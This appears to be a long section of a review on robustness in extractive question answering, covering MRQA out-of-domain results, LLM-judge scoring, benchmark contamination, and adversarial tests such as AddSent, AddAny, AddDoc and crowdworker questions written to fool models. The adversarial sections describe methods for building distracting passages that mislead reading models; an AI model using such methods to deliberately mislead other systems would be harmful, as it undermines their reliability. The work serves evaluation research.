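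Zero-shot and in-context models were well above the line, as were models prompt fine-tuned on only a few SQuAD examples. Models with a span layer stayed near the line when trained on equally few examples. In the large GPT models, effective robustness fell as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes a model too specialised to one dataset.

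The best in-context model and the best fine-tuned model had about the same average on the 15 other datasets, although the fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. The in-context model was above the line, and so more robust, but this average gives no reason to prefer it for unfamiliar text.

The comparison is also harder to interpret for zero-shot models, because SQuAD is as unfamiliar to them as the other 15 datasets. Fine-tuning teaches a model where SQuAD's annotators begin and end their answers, which raises its SQuAD score and moves it to the right on the plot. This advantage may grow with more training examples, which could explain some of the fall in effective robustness without the model getting worse at anything else.

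Three datasets departed from the general pattern. On the new Wikipedia questions, nearly all models scored about as well as on SQuAD. On DROP, the scores of fine-tuned models rose quickly once the models passed an F1 of about 70 on SQuAD. On SearchQA, better SQuAD scores brought only small gains, and among the zero-shot and in-context models, only GPT-J and the largest OPT model had an advantage.

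The test procedure may explain part of the SearchQA result. For in-context learning, Awadalla and colleagues cut each test passage to 200 tokens. Most SQuAD passages in MRQA would fit, since they average 137 tokens, but SearchQA contexts average 749, so the cut would often have removed the part with the answer. The same applies to TriviaQA, NewsQA, TextbookQA and DuoRC. The averages may therefore understate the robustness of in-context models.

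The study is also limited to SQuAD as the in-domain dataset, and the line might look different for models trained on news or search results. The architectures were pre-trained on different data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pre-training data. Most fully fine-tuned models had a single training run, although six runs of RoBERTa-Large differed very little in effective robustness.

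### Newer models on the same datasets

Awadalla and colleagues tested models available in 2022, so we can't tell from their results where newer encoders or today's large language models would fall relative to their line. Finding out would require running those models on SQuAD and the same 15 datasets, with the same scoring.

Much recent work uses the datasets for other purposes. *No Mean Feat* (2025) tests context compression, which shortens the text given to a language model to save computation. It trains on SQuAD, HotpotQA and NarrativeQA, and treats TriviaQA as out-of-domain. *Beyond Position Bias* (2026) reports EM on in-domain and out-of-domain datasets, including several from MRQA, after shortening the context by factors of 2 to 32. *SPARK* (2026), on keeping answers faithful to retrieved documents, counts all six Split I datasets as in-domain, including TriviaQA. These scores depend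 on the compression or retrieval method as well as the language model, and the papers differ in which datasets they call out-of-domain.

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested language models more directly in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*. They gave eight open models from 2023 and 2024 about 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, including HotpotQA and DROP. The models were not fine-tuned on the datasets, and the prompt asked them to reason before answering. Another language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, judged every answer that did not exactly match the reference. The table gives the results on DROP.

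| Model | EM | F1 | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.6 | 11.3 | 40.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.1 | 8.8 | 60.6 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 18.1 | 27.1 | 48.5 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 13.9 | 25.6 | 78.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.4 | 49.2 | 70.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 45.6 | 56.0 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0 | 45.1 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.2 | 50.8 | 83.3 |

These scores are not comparable with those in MRQA, whose version of DROP leaves out answers that a system has to calculate.

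### Scoring answers that a model writes itself

EM and F1 give these models lower scores than the judge does, and also rank them differently. Qwen 2 72B has a lower F1 than Qwen 2 7B, but the judge accepted 78.3 per cent of its answers and 48.5 per cent of the smaller model's. Gemma 2 27B leads Llama 3.1 70B by 11.4 points in EM but trails it by 8.0 according to the judge. On HotpotQA, Mixtral has an EM of 7.1, while the judge accepted 84.6 per cent of its answers.

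Most of the difference comes from how the models phrase their answers. When the reference is "2", a model that answers "two field goals were made" scores zero on both measures. A fine-tuned reader has learned how long the answers usually are, while a language model without fine-tuning tends to write a full sentence.

To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 1,288 answers to 161 questions, with only one of them labelling each answer. The judge's decisions had an average correlation of 0.85 with theirs, compared with 0.22 for EM and 0.40 for F1. The judge was much less reliable for job titles, where the correlation was 0.35 and it was more lenient than the researchers.

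This also affects effective robustness, because a model that loses more points for its phrasing on DROP than on SQuAD falls below the line even if it reads both equally well. In-context examples reduce the problem by showing the model how short an answer should be. Comparing language models with BERT-style readers would therefore require the same judge for both kinds of model, on SQuAD and on the other datasets.

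A model asked to copy the answer exactly may still make mistakes. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and code, as well as random strings. Three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters had an average EM of 51.9. They did worst on contracts, at 13.7, where they also had to put the clauses into a structured format. The best of three other models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 56.0 on contracts. In most errors, the model either replaced a word or character partway through or kept copying past the end of the passage.

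These failures are probably much rarer on MRQA's datasets, where most answers are only a few words long and the scoring ignores case and punctuation. The copied passages in the scientific articles often ran to more than 100 tokens, and one wrong character made the whole answer wrong. Fine-tuning on the task raised the three open models' average EM to 91.3, so a large part of the problem is following the required format and boundaries. A span reader can't make copying errors, because it returns two positions in the passage, but it can still choose the wrong positions.

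### Test questions in the pre-training data

A model may also have been trained on the test material. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a search tool for very large text collections to look for 24 benchmarks in the kind of data language models train on. It splits each test entry into overlapping 50-character strings and counts the entry as "dirty" if at least 80 per cent of them appear in the collection. The table gives the share of dirty entries in a sample of 1,000 from SQuAD.

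| Text collection | Data up to | Dirty SQuAD entries |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2020 | 2.8% |
| DCLM-baseline | 2022 | 40.1% |
| Common Crawl, 2025-05 | early 2025 | 2.7% |
| Common Crawl, 2025-08 | early 2025 | 33.0% |

For reading datasets, the search covered only the passages, not the questions. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which many websites copy, so finding them in the training data doesn't show that a model has also seen the questions and answers. Having seen only the passages is a milder problem, and BERT already had it because its pre-training data included Wikipedia. But the questions and answers have been public for years, so they may be in the training data too.

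Contamination can distort effective robustness in either direction. If a model has memorised SQuAD answers but not those of the other datasets, its SQuAD score is too high and it appears less robust than it is. If it has memorised the other datasets too, its out-of-domain scores rise and it appears more robust. Large models trained on web text are the most exposed, including the zero-shot and in-context models that were above the line in 2022. New questions on recent texts, collected the way Miller and colleagues collected theirs, would avoid the problem until they too appeared in training data.

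## Adversarial tests on SQuAD and similar datasets

MRQA tested models on datasets that other researchers had collected for their own purposes. Adversarial tests use inputs altered or written to make models fail while people can still answer correctly. The best-known example, from 2017, added one misleading sentence to each SQuAD passage and cut the average F1 of sixteen published models by more than half.

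### Four uses of the word "adversarial"

Research on question answering uses "adversarial" for two kinds of test and two kinds of training:

- Researchers alter existing test examples, for instance by adding misleading text to the passage.
- People write new questions while a live model tries to answer them, and keep the ones it gets wrong.
- A program makes small changes to the numbers that represent each word during training, in the direction that raises the model's loss fastest, and the model learns to answer correctly anyway.
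- In domain-adversarial training, the reader learns to hide which dataset an example came from.

The MRQA 2019 entry from 42Maru and Samsung Research used domain-adversarial training. The organisers did not alter any passages to mislead the systems, so the out-of-domain scores do not measure performance on adversarial passages. The crowdworkers who created DROP, a Split II dataset, had to write questions that a reading comprehension model answered wrongly, but they did so before the competition.

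### Adversarial accuracy

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, defined an adversary A as a procedure that takes a test example (a passage p, a question q and an answer a) and returns an altered one. It may also query the model f that it is testing. If v is the F1 of the model's answer and N is the number of test questions, then

standard accuracy = (1/N) Σ v((p, q, a), f)

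adversarial accuracy = (1/N) Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

Because A can depend on f, two models may face different versions of the same passage.

An altered example must be valid, meaning that a person would judge the answer correct for the altered passage and question. Otherwise the test would penalise models for answering correctly. The example must also be close to the original, or it would be a question from a different dataset.

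With images, researchers can make adversarial examples by adding noise too faint for a person to notice. This doesn't work for text, because changing a single word can alter a sentence's meaning. Jia and Liang therefore kept the original passage, question and answer, and added a sentence at the end of the passage. The example stays valid as long as the new sentence doesn't contradict the correct answer. They avoided the middle of the passage, where an extra sentence could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

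### AddSent, AddOneSent and AddAny

Jia and Liang's main test, AddSent, builds a sentence that resembles the question but is about something else. Their example question is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. The program changes the question's meaning. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and replaces names and numbers with a similar word. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
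2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a list with one entry for each of 26 types. Here the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others throw out versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the correct answer.

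This leaves up to five sentences. AddSent runs the model on each one and counts only the worst answer. If the first step changes no words, or the crowdworkers reject every sentence, the test uses the original passage.

AddOneSent picks one of the approved sentences at random. It never queries the model, so every model gets the same passages.

AddAny builds a ten-word sequence that need not be grammatical. It starts with random common words and goes through them in random order. At each position it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever word lowers the model's expected F1 most. The search can take thousands of queries per question and needs the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers. The result is gibberish full of words from the question. A variant called AddCommon uses only common words.

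### Results from 2017

Jia and Liang randomly sampled 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. They designed the tests using four models (single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM), then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve other models. The table gives average F1. The AddOneSent model averages are calculated from the individual scores.

| | Original | AddSent | AddOneSent | AddCommon | AddAny |
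|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen models | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 | – | – |
| Four main models | 75.7 | 31.3 | 43.4 | 46.1 | 6.7 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 | – | – |

Every model scored much lower on the adversarial tests, including the twelve that were not used to design them. The ranking of the models also changed. The ReasoNet ensemble, which scored highest on SQuAD, fell from 81.1 to 39.4 on AddSent, while a single Mnemonic Reader model fell from 78.5 to 46.6.

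People lost 13.1 points on AddSent, but most of this probably comes from how the test counts errors. Three crowdworkers answered each version of a passage, and Jia and Liang took the majority answer. AddSent then kept the worst result from up to five versions. If a group makes an unrelated mistake on 5 per cent of versions, it has a 23 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of making at least one in five versions. When people answered the original correctly but got AddSent wrong, their answer came from the added sentence in 27.3 per cent of cases, compared with 96.6 per cent for the four main models. AddOneSent gives a fairer comparison: people lost 3.4 points and the sixteen models lost 28.8.

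The added sentences also almost never contradicted the correct answer. In 100 cases where the BiDAF ensemble failed, Jia and Liang found one contradiction, caused by the program replacing "Muslim" with "Islamic".

AddAny works much better when it searches against the model under test. The single BiDAF model scored 4.8 on word sequences built to mislead it, but 50.4 and 57.1 on those built against the two Match-LSTM models. AddSent's sentences transfer better between models. The single BiDAF model scored 34.3 on sentences selected against it and between 38.3 and 40.3 on those selected against the other three models, all below its 45.7 on AddOneSent.

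### Overstability

Jia and Liang describe the weakness of reading comprehension models as overstability, in which they give the same answer even though the meaning of the text has changed. For example, a model asked which city Tesla moved to in 1880 may treat "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as if it were about Tesla. Image classifiers often have the opposite weakness, oversensitivity, and change their answer when the picture has not changed in any way that matters.

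This looks like the word-matching shortcut that other researchers later measured in BERT readers, and two further results fit that explanation. The question shared a run of four words with the original passage in 41.5 per cent of the cases where the BiDAF ensemble withstood AddSent, and in 21.0 per cent of the cases where it failed. The model also did better on short questions. AddSent changes at least one word of the question, which can be enough to make the added sentence irrelevant to a short question, while a long question still shares many words with the added sentence. But AddCommon does not deliberately copy words from the question and still lowered average F1 to 46.1, so word matching is probably not the only cause.

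### Training on adversarial examples

Jia and Liang also retrained BiDAF with such sentences in the training data, generating them with the first three steps of AddSent. Its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and its score on the original questions hardly changed (75.8 before, 75.1 after). They then changed the test by putting the added sentence at the start of the passage and using different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". On this version the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the original. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

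Very high scores on AddSent should therefore be checked against the training data. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, 2026) report that ELECTRA-base, a successor to BERT, reached an EM of 68.9 on AddSent when trained on SQuAD alone. Training it on data that was about one-fifth AddSent examples raised the score to 88.4. Adding a loss that rewards the model for scoring the correct name or date above others of the same type raised it to 89.9, only 0.8 points below the same model's EM on SQuAD.

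Two things make this result hard to interpret. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh do not explain how they kept the AddSent training examples separate from the test examples, and they did not try a modified version of AddSent like Jia and Liang's. They also report 10,570 SQuAD questions in the mixture, exactly the size of the SQuAD development set they test on, so the model may have been trained on its test questions.

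Gradient-based training does not use misleading sentences at all. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, applied it to BERT-Large. If x stands for the vectors of the input words and y for the correct answer, the program calculates the gradient g of the loss L with respect to x. It then takes a small step in that direction and trains on both versions:

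r = ε · g / ‖g‖

total loss = L(x, y) + L(x + r, y)

The step size ε is about 1 per cent of the size of x. The best model was also trained in a similar way on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, without using their labels. Its F1 on SQuAD's development set was 92.4, against 91.4 for ordinary BERT. It also raised F1 from 61.0 to 63.5 on AddSent and from 71.1 to 72.5 on AddOneSent.

The larger gain on AddSent may not mean that the model became more robust, because AddSent also left more room for improvement. On the logit scale, the gain was 0.13 on SQuAD, 0.11 on AddSent and 0.07 on AddOneSent. Yang and colleagues also conclude that the model had mostly improved in general. The method helped most on passages with many rare words, whose vectors get little ordinary training.

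The same comparison includes KAR, an older reader that uses WordNet. It scored 7.9 points below BERT on SQuAD but 1.2 points above it on AddOneSent. AddSent uses WordNet to choose antonyms, so KAR's use of WordNet may help it on these tests in particular.

### Later models on AddSent

AddSent scores have risen a lot since 2017, but recent models still score much lower on AddSent than on SQuAD. When Wang and Lee trained ELECTRA-small on five datasets with their debiasing method in 2026, the gap shrank only from 26.5 to 25.4 points.

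Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, compared ways of fine-tuning language models. RoBERTa-large lost 14.7 points on AddSent, and OPT-13B, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, lost 14.9. On a fixed set of AddAny passages, they lost only 1.7 and 1.3 points. A fixed set omits AddAny's search for text that fools the model under test, which is probably why AddAny now lowers scores so little.

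| Reader | Source | SQuAD F1 | AddSent F1 | AddOneSent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, single | Jia and Liang, 2017 | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 |
| BERT-Large | Yang and colleagues, 2019 | 91.4 | 61.0 | 71.1 |
| BERT-Large, gradient-based training | Yang and colleagues, 2019 | 92.4 | 63.5 | 72.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 92.4 | 77.7 | – |
| OPT-13B | Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 78.6 | 63.7 | – |
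| ELECTRA-small | Wang and Lee, 2026 | 85.9 | 59.4 | 69.1 |
| ELECTRA-small, five datasets and bias correction | Wang and Lee, 2026 | 87.4 | 62.0 | 71.5 |

These teams ran the tests separately, so small differences between rows mean little.

Liu and colleagues conclude that training all of a model's weights makes it more robust than training only a few. The evidence from AddSent is mixed. Full fine-tuning scored highest for RoBERTa-base and OPT-13B, but for RoBERTa-large it scored 77.7, slightly below two methods that train few parameters (79.4 and 78.4). Awadalla and colleagues had found no noticeable difference between the two approaches on unaltered datasets.

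Researchers have also sorted the errors on these tests by type, with very different results. Wang and Lee attributed 61 of 100 errors to word matching, 25 to numerical reasoning and 14 to confusion between names, but their examples of all three types involve the same mistake. Asked what position Von Miller plays, the model answered "hamster" because the added sentence gives that as Otto Baker's position. Wang and Lee class this as confusion between names, though it is just as much a case of word matching. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh linked 40.4 per cent of ELECTRA-small's errors to negation, which isn't one of Wang and Lee's categories.

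### Misleading paragraphs in HotpotQA

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, sampled 50 of HotpotQA's "bridge" questions, found that 26 had a one-paragraph shortcut, and built the AddDoc test to block such shortcuts. For example, a question may ask where the company that once employed the singer Sachin Warrier has its headquarters. One paragraph names the company as Tata Consultancy Services, and the other gives its headquarters as Mumbai. If no other paragraph mentions a headquarters, a reader can find "Mumbai" without knowing which company the question is about.

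AddDoc copies the paragraph that contains the answer, changes "Mumbai" to "Delhi", and replaces the company's name with an unrelated title, such as "Valencia Street Circuit". The copy contains a wrong answer that fits the shortcut, but nothing connects it to Sachin Warrier. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 examples and found none in which the new paragraphs contradicted the correct answer. Each new paragraph replaces an irrelevant one, so the number of paragraphs stays the same.

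The table gives EM for readers without BERT-style pre-training. The two-step readers process the question in two stages, and some readers also learn to mark the sentences that support the answer.

| Reader | Ordinary training, original test | Ordinary training, AddDoc | Training with AddDoc, original test | Training with AddDoc, AddDoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 42.3 | 26.7 | 41.6 | 37.7 |
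| One-step, marks evidence | 43.1 | 34.0 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
| Two-step | 47.7 | 34.7 | 45.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-step, marks evidence | 46.4 | 32.3 | 47.1 | 46.9 |

The one-step reader lost more than a third of its score on AddDoc. Requiring it to mark the evidence reduced the loss, probably because it then had to find the paragraph about Sachin Warrier as well as the one about headquarters. Training with AddDoc paragraphs helped all four readers. The randomly chosen title of an added paragraph would normally appear nowhere else in the context, so a reader could learn to ignore such paragraphs. To prevent this shortcut, Jiang and Bansal added a genuine paragraph with the same title. But they tested the retrained readers only on variations of AddDoc, and using eight misleading paragraphs instead of four lowered the one-step reader's EM from 37.7 to 34.1.

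Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that AddDoc is too easy for large language models because its false paragraph isn't connected to any other. They had GPT-4 write pairs of paragraphs that form a complete but false chain of reasoning. One question is who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 driving game by Bally Midway. The game is *Spy Hunter*, and the correct answer is Adam Dawes. The added paragraphs describe a different 1983 game, by Atari, and a 2003 remake of it by Jonathan Fields. GPT-4 answered correctly without these paragraphs, but answered "Jonathan Fields" when they were included.

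The false chains reduced the F1 of the tested language models by up to 45 per cent, while people had no difficulty finding the correct answer. Words in the wrong place did not mislead the models much, so the models' weakness seems different from that of the 2017 reading models. But the tested models, which also included Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are now several generations old.

Distracting text can lower scores even if nobody wrote it for that purpose. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) reports an experiment on Natural Questions in which language models received the correct passage together with an irrelevant one. Accuracy dropped by 6 to 11 points, depending on the model, when the irrelevant passage was strongly distracting, meaning that a model shown only that passage would attempt an answer more than 80 per cent of the time instead of declining.

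### Questions written against a model

AddSent and AddDoc each test one weakness that its designers already suspected. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) let crowdworkers look for weaknesses themselves. A worker read a SQuAD-style passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer, and a reader model trained on SQuAD answered the same question. If the model's answer had an F1 above 40 per cent against the worker's, the worker lost and tried again. The researchers collected 12,000 questions against each of BiDAF, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. Workers won 59.4 per cent of the time against BiDAF and 44.0 per cent against RoBERTa.

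A model may fail a question because the question is bad, so three other people tried to answer each development and test question. The researchers discarded a question if none of the three gave the expected answer. The table shows F1 on the remaining questions.

| | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, trained on SQuAD | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
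| BERT, trained on SQuAD | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa, trained on SQuAD | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| RoBERTa, trained on SQuAD and all three sets | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |
| People | – | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

RoBERTa scored 47 points below people on the questions written against it. The gap partly reflects how the researchers selected the questions. They kept only those that one trained copy of the model got wrong, so that copy scores zero EM by design. When they retrained BERT on the same data with different random starting values, it scored 19.7 EM on the development questions that the original copy had all failed. Some of the difficulty is therefore specific to the copy the questions were written against.

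Training on these questions improved scores on other tests, unlike training BiDAF on AddSent. RoBERTa trained on 10,000 questions written to fool BiDAF scored 39.9 on the set written to fool RoBERTa, compared with 22.1 after training on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions. On the extractive part of DROP it scored 55.4 instead of 39.4, though DROP's writers also had to fool BiDAF, so DROP may be difficult in similar ways to the training questions. On Natural Questions, which was collected without a model, the score rose from 62.8 to 66.9. The score on SQuAD itself fell by 2.8 points, but this drop disappeared when the researchers added the new questions to the full SQuAD training set instead of using them alone.

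Researchers still use these questions to test large language models. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced passages with versions from Wikipedia's editing history and kept only questions whose answer still appeared in the new text. On SQuAD, sixteen BERT-type readers lost at most about 1.5 per cent of their F1. On the three sets from Bartolo and colleagues, the score of Llama-3.1-8B fell by 11.1, 14.4 and 8.5 per cent. A model can therefore lose a sizeable part of its score on hard questions just because an editor, with no intent to mislead, has reworded the passage.

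## Why robustness scores from different papers are hard to compare

The AddSent scores in the previous section come from teams that prepared their data, trained their models and combined their results separately. So do most published question answering scores, even when two papers seem to describe the same model on the same test. The resulting differences in scores are often larger than the gain from a better training method.

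### One name, several datasets

On HotpotQA, BERT-Base has an EM of 24.2 in the study by Talmor and Berant and 59.8 in the MRQA repository. Talmor and Berant used ten retrieved paragraphs and trained on HotpotQA alone, while the MRQA organisers used only the two relevant paragraphs and trained on all six Split I datasets.

A third result helps to separate the effects of these two changes. As a reference for their adaptation method, Yue and colleagues trained BERT-Base on MRQA's version of HotpotQA alone, and it scored 56.8. The five additional training datasets therefore explain only about 3 of the 35.6 points, and most of the rest probably comes from the choice of paragraphs.

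The table gives scores for BERT-Base on four datasets, with the model trained and tested on the same dataset each time. Sen and Saffari report only F1, and Talmor and Berant report only EM.

| Dataset | Talmor and Berant, EM | Yue and colleagues, EM | MRQA repository, EM | Yue and colleagues, F1 | MRQA repository, F1 | Sen and Saffari, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 24.2 | 56.8 | 59.8 | 73.9 | 76.6 | – |
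| TriviaQA | 60.7 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 70.3 | 71.6 | 58.7 |
| NewsQA | 46.0 | 50.0 | 50.8 | 64.6 | 66.8 | 60.1 |
| Natural Questions | – | 65.8 | 65.4 | 78.1 | 77.4 | 73.5 |

Yue and colleagues used the same converted data as the MRQA organisers. Although they trained on one dataset at a time, their F1 scores are within 3 points of the repository's on all four datasets. The other two studies used different versions of the data, and their scores differ much more.

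Sen and Saffari compared their BERT F1 score of 73.5 on Natural Questions with a published score of 52.7. The published score comes from the original task, in which the model reads a whole Wikipedia page, while Sen and Saffari gave their model only the paragraph that the annotator had chosen. The 20.8-point difference therefore reflects an easier task rather than an improvement in BERT.

Their changes made other datasets harder. On QuAC they removed the earlier turns of each conversation and got 33.3, against a published 54.4. On NewsQA they kept unanswerable questions and got 60.1, against a published 66.8. They attribute the NewsQA difference to the unanswerable questions. But the 66.8 comes from a paper by an MRQA team, and the MRQA repository lists the same figure for a BERT-Base model trained on six datasets, so the additional training data may explain some of the 6.7-point difference.

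Two papers that both cite MRQA may have used different files, because the organisers corrected the data three times in 2019. On 29 May they repaired a list of answer positions that had been cut short, on 13 June they removed duplicate contexts from HotpotQA, and on 12 July they fixed small discrepancies in exact match.

### One baseline, two sets of figures

The two published in-domain scores for BERT-Large differ, and so do the scores for BERT-Base and for Split II. The table compares the repository's macro-averaged F1 scores on development questions with those in the paper by Fisch and colleagues.

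| Baseline | Split I, repository | Split I, paper | Split II, repository | Split II, paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 76.0 | 74.7 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| BERT-Large | 77.9 | 76.3 | 58.7 | 57.1 |

The repository's figures are higher in all four comparisons. This could be chance, because the Split I and Split II scores come from the same trained models, so there are only two independent comparisons. A difference in code or data could also explain it.

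Whether a method seems to work can depend on the baseline. The domain-adversarial system from 42Maru and Samsung Research, which builds on BERT-Large, scored 76.8 on Split I (in-domain) and 57.1 on Split II's development questions (out-of-domain). That is 0.5 points above the paper's baseline in-domain and equal to it out-of-domain, but 1.1 and 1.6 points below the repository's baseline.

There are three published Split II scores for nominally the same BERT-Large baseline, including Fuji Xerox's own 60.5. They span 3.4 points, more than the 2.2 points the team then gained from its three methods together.

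### Development questions used as test questions

Split I has no hidden test questions, so Yue and colleagues used its development sets as test sets. Sen and Saffari did the same with their five datasets because most of the original test sets are hidden. Talmor and Berant also reported development scores.

This does little harm if researchers make all their choices on other data, as Yue and colleagues did when choosing which version of their estimator to keep. Otherwise the reported score is too high by an amount that readers can't work out.

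A paper's test set can also contain a different mix of questions from the standard one. *QAGAN* (Shrivastava and Wang, 2022) applied domain-adversarial training to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, training it on SQuAD, NewsQA and Natural Questions and testing it on DuoRC, RACE and RelationExtraction. The out-of-domain data appears to be MRQA's development data split into three parts. For DuoRC, the 127 training, 126 validation and 1,248 test questions add up to 1,501, the size of MRQA's DuoRC development set.

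Three versions of Shrivastava and Wang's model had an F1 between 58.2 and 58.9 on the test part, while no version scored above 51.0 on the validation part. The different mix of datasets in the two parts probably explains the gap. Each of the three datasets supplies a third of the validation questions, but RelationExtraction, the easiest, supplies 62 per cent of the test questions. If they averaged over questions, this raised the test score. A macro-average over the three datasets would have avoided this.

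### The worst variant or the average variant

AddSent scores a model on its worst answer across up to five misleading sentences per question, while AddOneSent uses one of those sentences, chosen at random. The same model will therefore score lower on AddSent, even if it handles individual sentences equally well in both tests.

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p on each of k variants, and its errors on different variants are independent. The probability that it gets all of them right is

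P(all correct) = pᵏ

If a model answers 90 per cent of question variants correctly, its average score over the variants is 90 per cent. A worst-case score counts a question as correct only if the model answers every variant of it correctly. With five variants per question and independent errors, the same model's worst-case score is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. To reach 90 per cent in the worst case, it would have to answer 97.9 per cent of individual variants correctly.

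A model's errors on the AddSent variants of a question are not independent, because all the variants are corrections of one machine-written sentence. A model misled by one variant will often be misled by the others. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, BERT-Large had an F1 of 71.1 on AddOneSent and 61.0 on AddSent. If every question had five variants with independent errors, and F1 were a probability of success, the AddSent score would be about 18. Some questions have fewer than five variants, but this can't account for most of the difference, so the errors must overlap a great deal.

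The difference between AddOneSent and AddSent scores also varies between models, so no fixed correction turns one score into the other. In Jia and Liang's results, it ranges from 7.2 points for a simple statistical model to 12.7 for the BiDAF ensemble, which is enough to change the ranking. The BiDAF ensemble beats Dynamic Chunk Reader on AddOneSent, 46.9 to 45.1, but loses to it on AddSent, 34.2 to 37.8.

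How the test file is organised can also change the score. If each variant has its own row, the ordinary SQuAD script averages over the rows. A model that answers four of a question's five variants correctly then gets credit for four rows out of five, whereas Jia and Liang's rule would give it zero for that question. Questions with five variants also count five times as much as questions with one.

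A row average can even look like a worst-case score. If a model has an F1 of 86 on unaltered questions and 48 on altered ones, it averages 67 on a file with one altered row for every unaltered row, and 57.5 on a file with three. The second average is lower only because the file has a larger share of altered rows, but it makes the test look harder.

Wang and Lee don't explain how they combined the AddSent variants. Their baseline's F1 is 9.7 points lower on AddSent than on AddOneSent. This fits the worst-case rule, but a row average over files like those in the example would produce about the same difference. Their scores can be compared with one another, but not safely with the 2017 or 2019 results.

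Researchers still score robustness in different ways. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 large language models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in 136 families of four related questions. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related questions.

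In a selection of 12 of these models, the lenient score, which allows several attempts, ranged from 98.5 to 100 per cent, while the strict score ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 per cent. These questions include images and are not extractive, but the scoring rule would have the same effect on a reading test with several versions of each passage.

### Gains that appear on the unaltered test too

Wang and Lee's five-dataset model gained 2.6 F1 points on AddSent and 1.5 on SQuAD, so the gap between the two tests narrowed by only 1.1 points. On exact match, AddSent rose by 2.2 points and SQuAD by 1.8, which narrowed the gap by only 0.4 points, from 25.3 to 24.9.

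On the logit scale, the model improved by 0.13 on SQuAD and 0.11 on AddSent. The method made the model better, but there is little sign that it made the model more resistant to misleading sentences in particular.

Wang and Lee also checked 100 errors that the original model had made on the two adversarial tests, and found that the new model corrected 7 of them. This count covers only questions that the original model got wrong, so it can only show improvement. Retraining the original model from a different random start would probably have corrected a few as well. A fair count would also include questions that the original model got right and the new one got wrong.

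### Percentages and percentage points

Shrivastava and Wang report that their method improves EM by 15.2 per cent and F1 by 5.6 per cent on unfamiliar data. These gains are relative to the starting scores. EM rose 4.7 points, from 30.89 to 35.60, and F1 rose 2.7 points, from 48.29 to 51.00. The same gain in points is a larger percentage of a lower starting score, and from a starting score of 80, a gain of 4.7 points would be only 5.9 per cent.

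The comparison is also uneven because the improved model had trained on a few hundred questions from the three target datasets and the baseline had not. When Shrivastava and Wang gave the baseline this additional training, it scored 34.03 EM and 49.68 F1. The improved model beat that version by 1.6 points of EM and 1.3 of F1. The EM gain is about six of the roughly 380 validation questions.

| Comparison | EM gain in points | F1 gain in points |
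|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned QAGAN against the plain baseline | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Fine-tuned QAGAN against the fine-tuned baseline | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Best QAGAN on the full MRQA data, against the baseline | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The last row comes from training on all six Split I datasets and testing on all six in Split II. Shrivastava and Wang tried four versions in this setting, and the other three had a lower average F1 than the baseline.

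The source of the gain is also uncertain. The best versions predict the end of the answer from the predicted start, which a model could also do without domain-adversarial training. Before fine-tuning, every version that lacked this feature and used only the original training data had a lower F1 than the baseline. Shrivastava and Wang did not test a model with the feature but without adversarial training, so the feature alone may explain the improvement.

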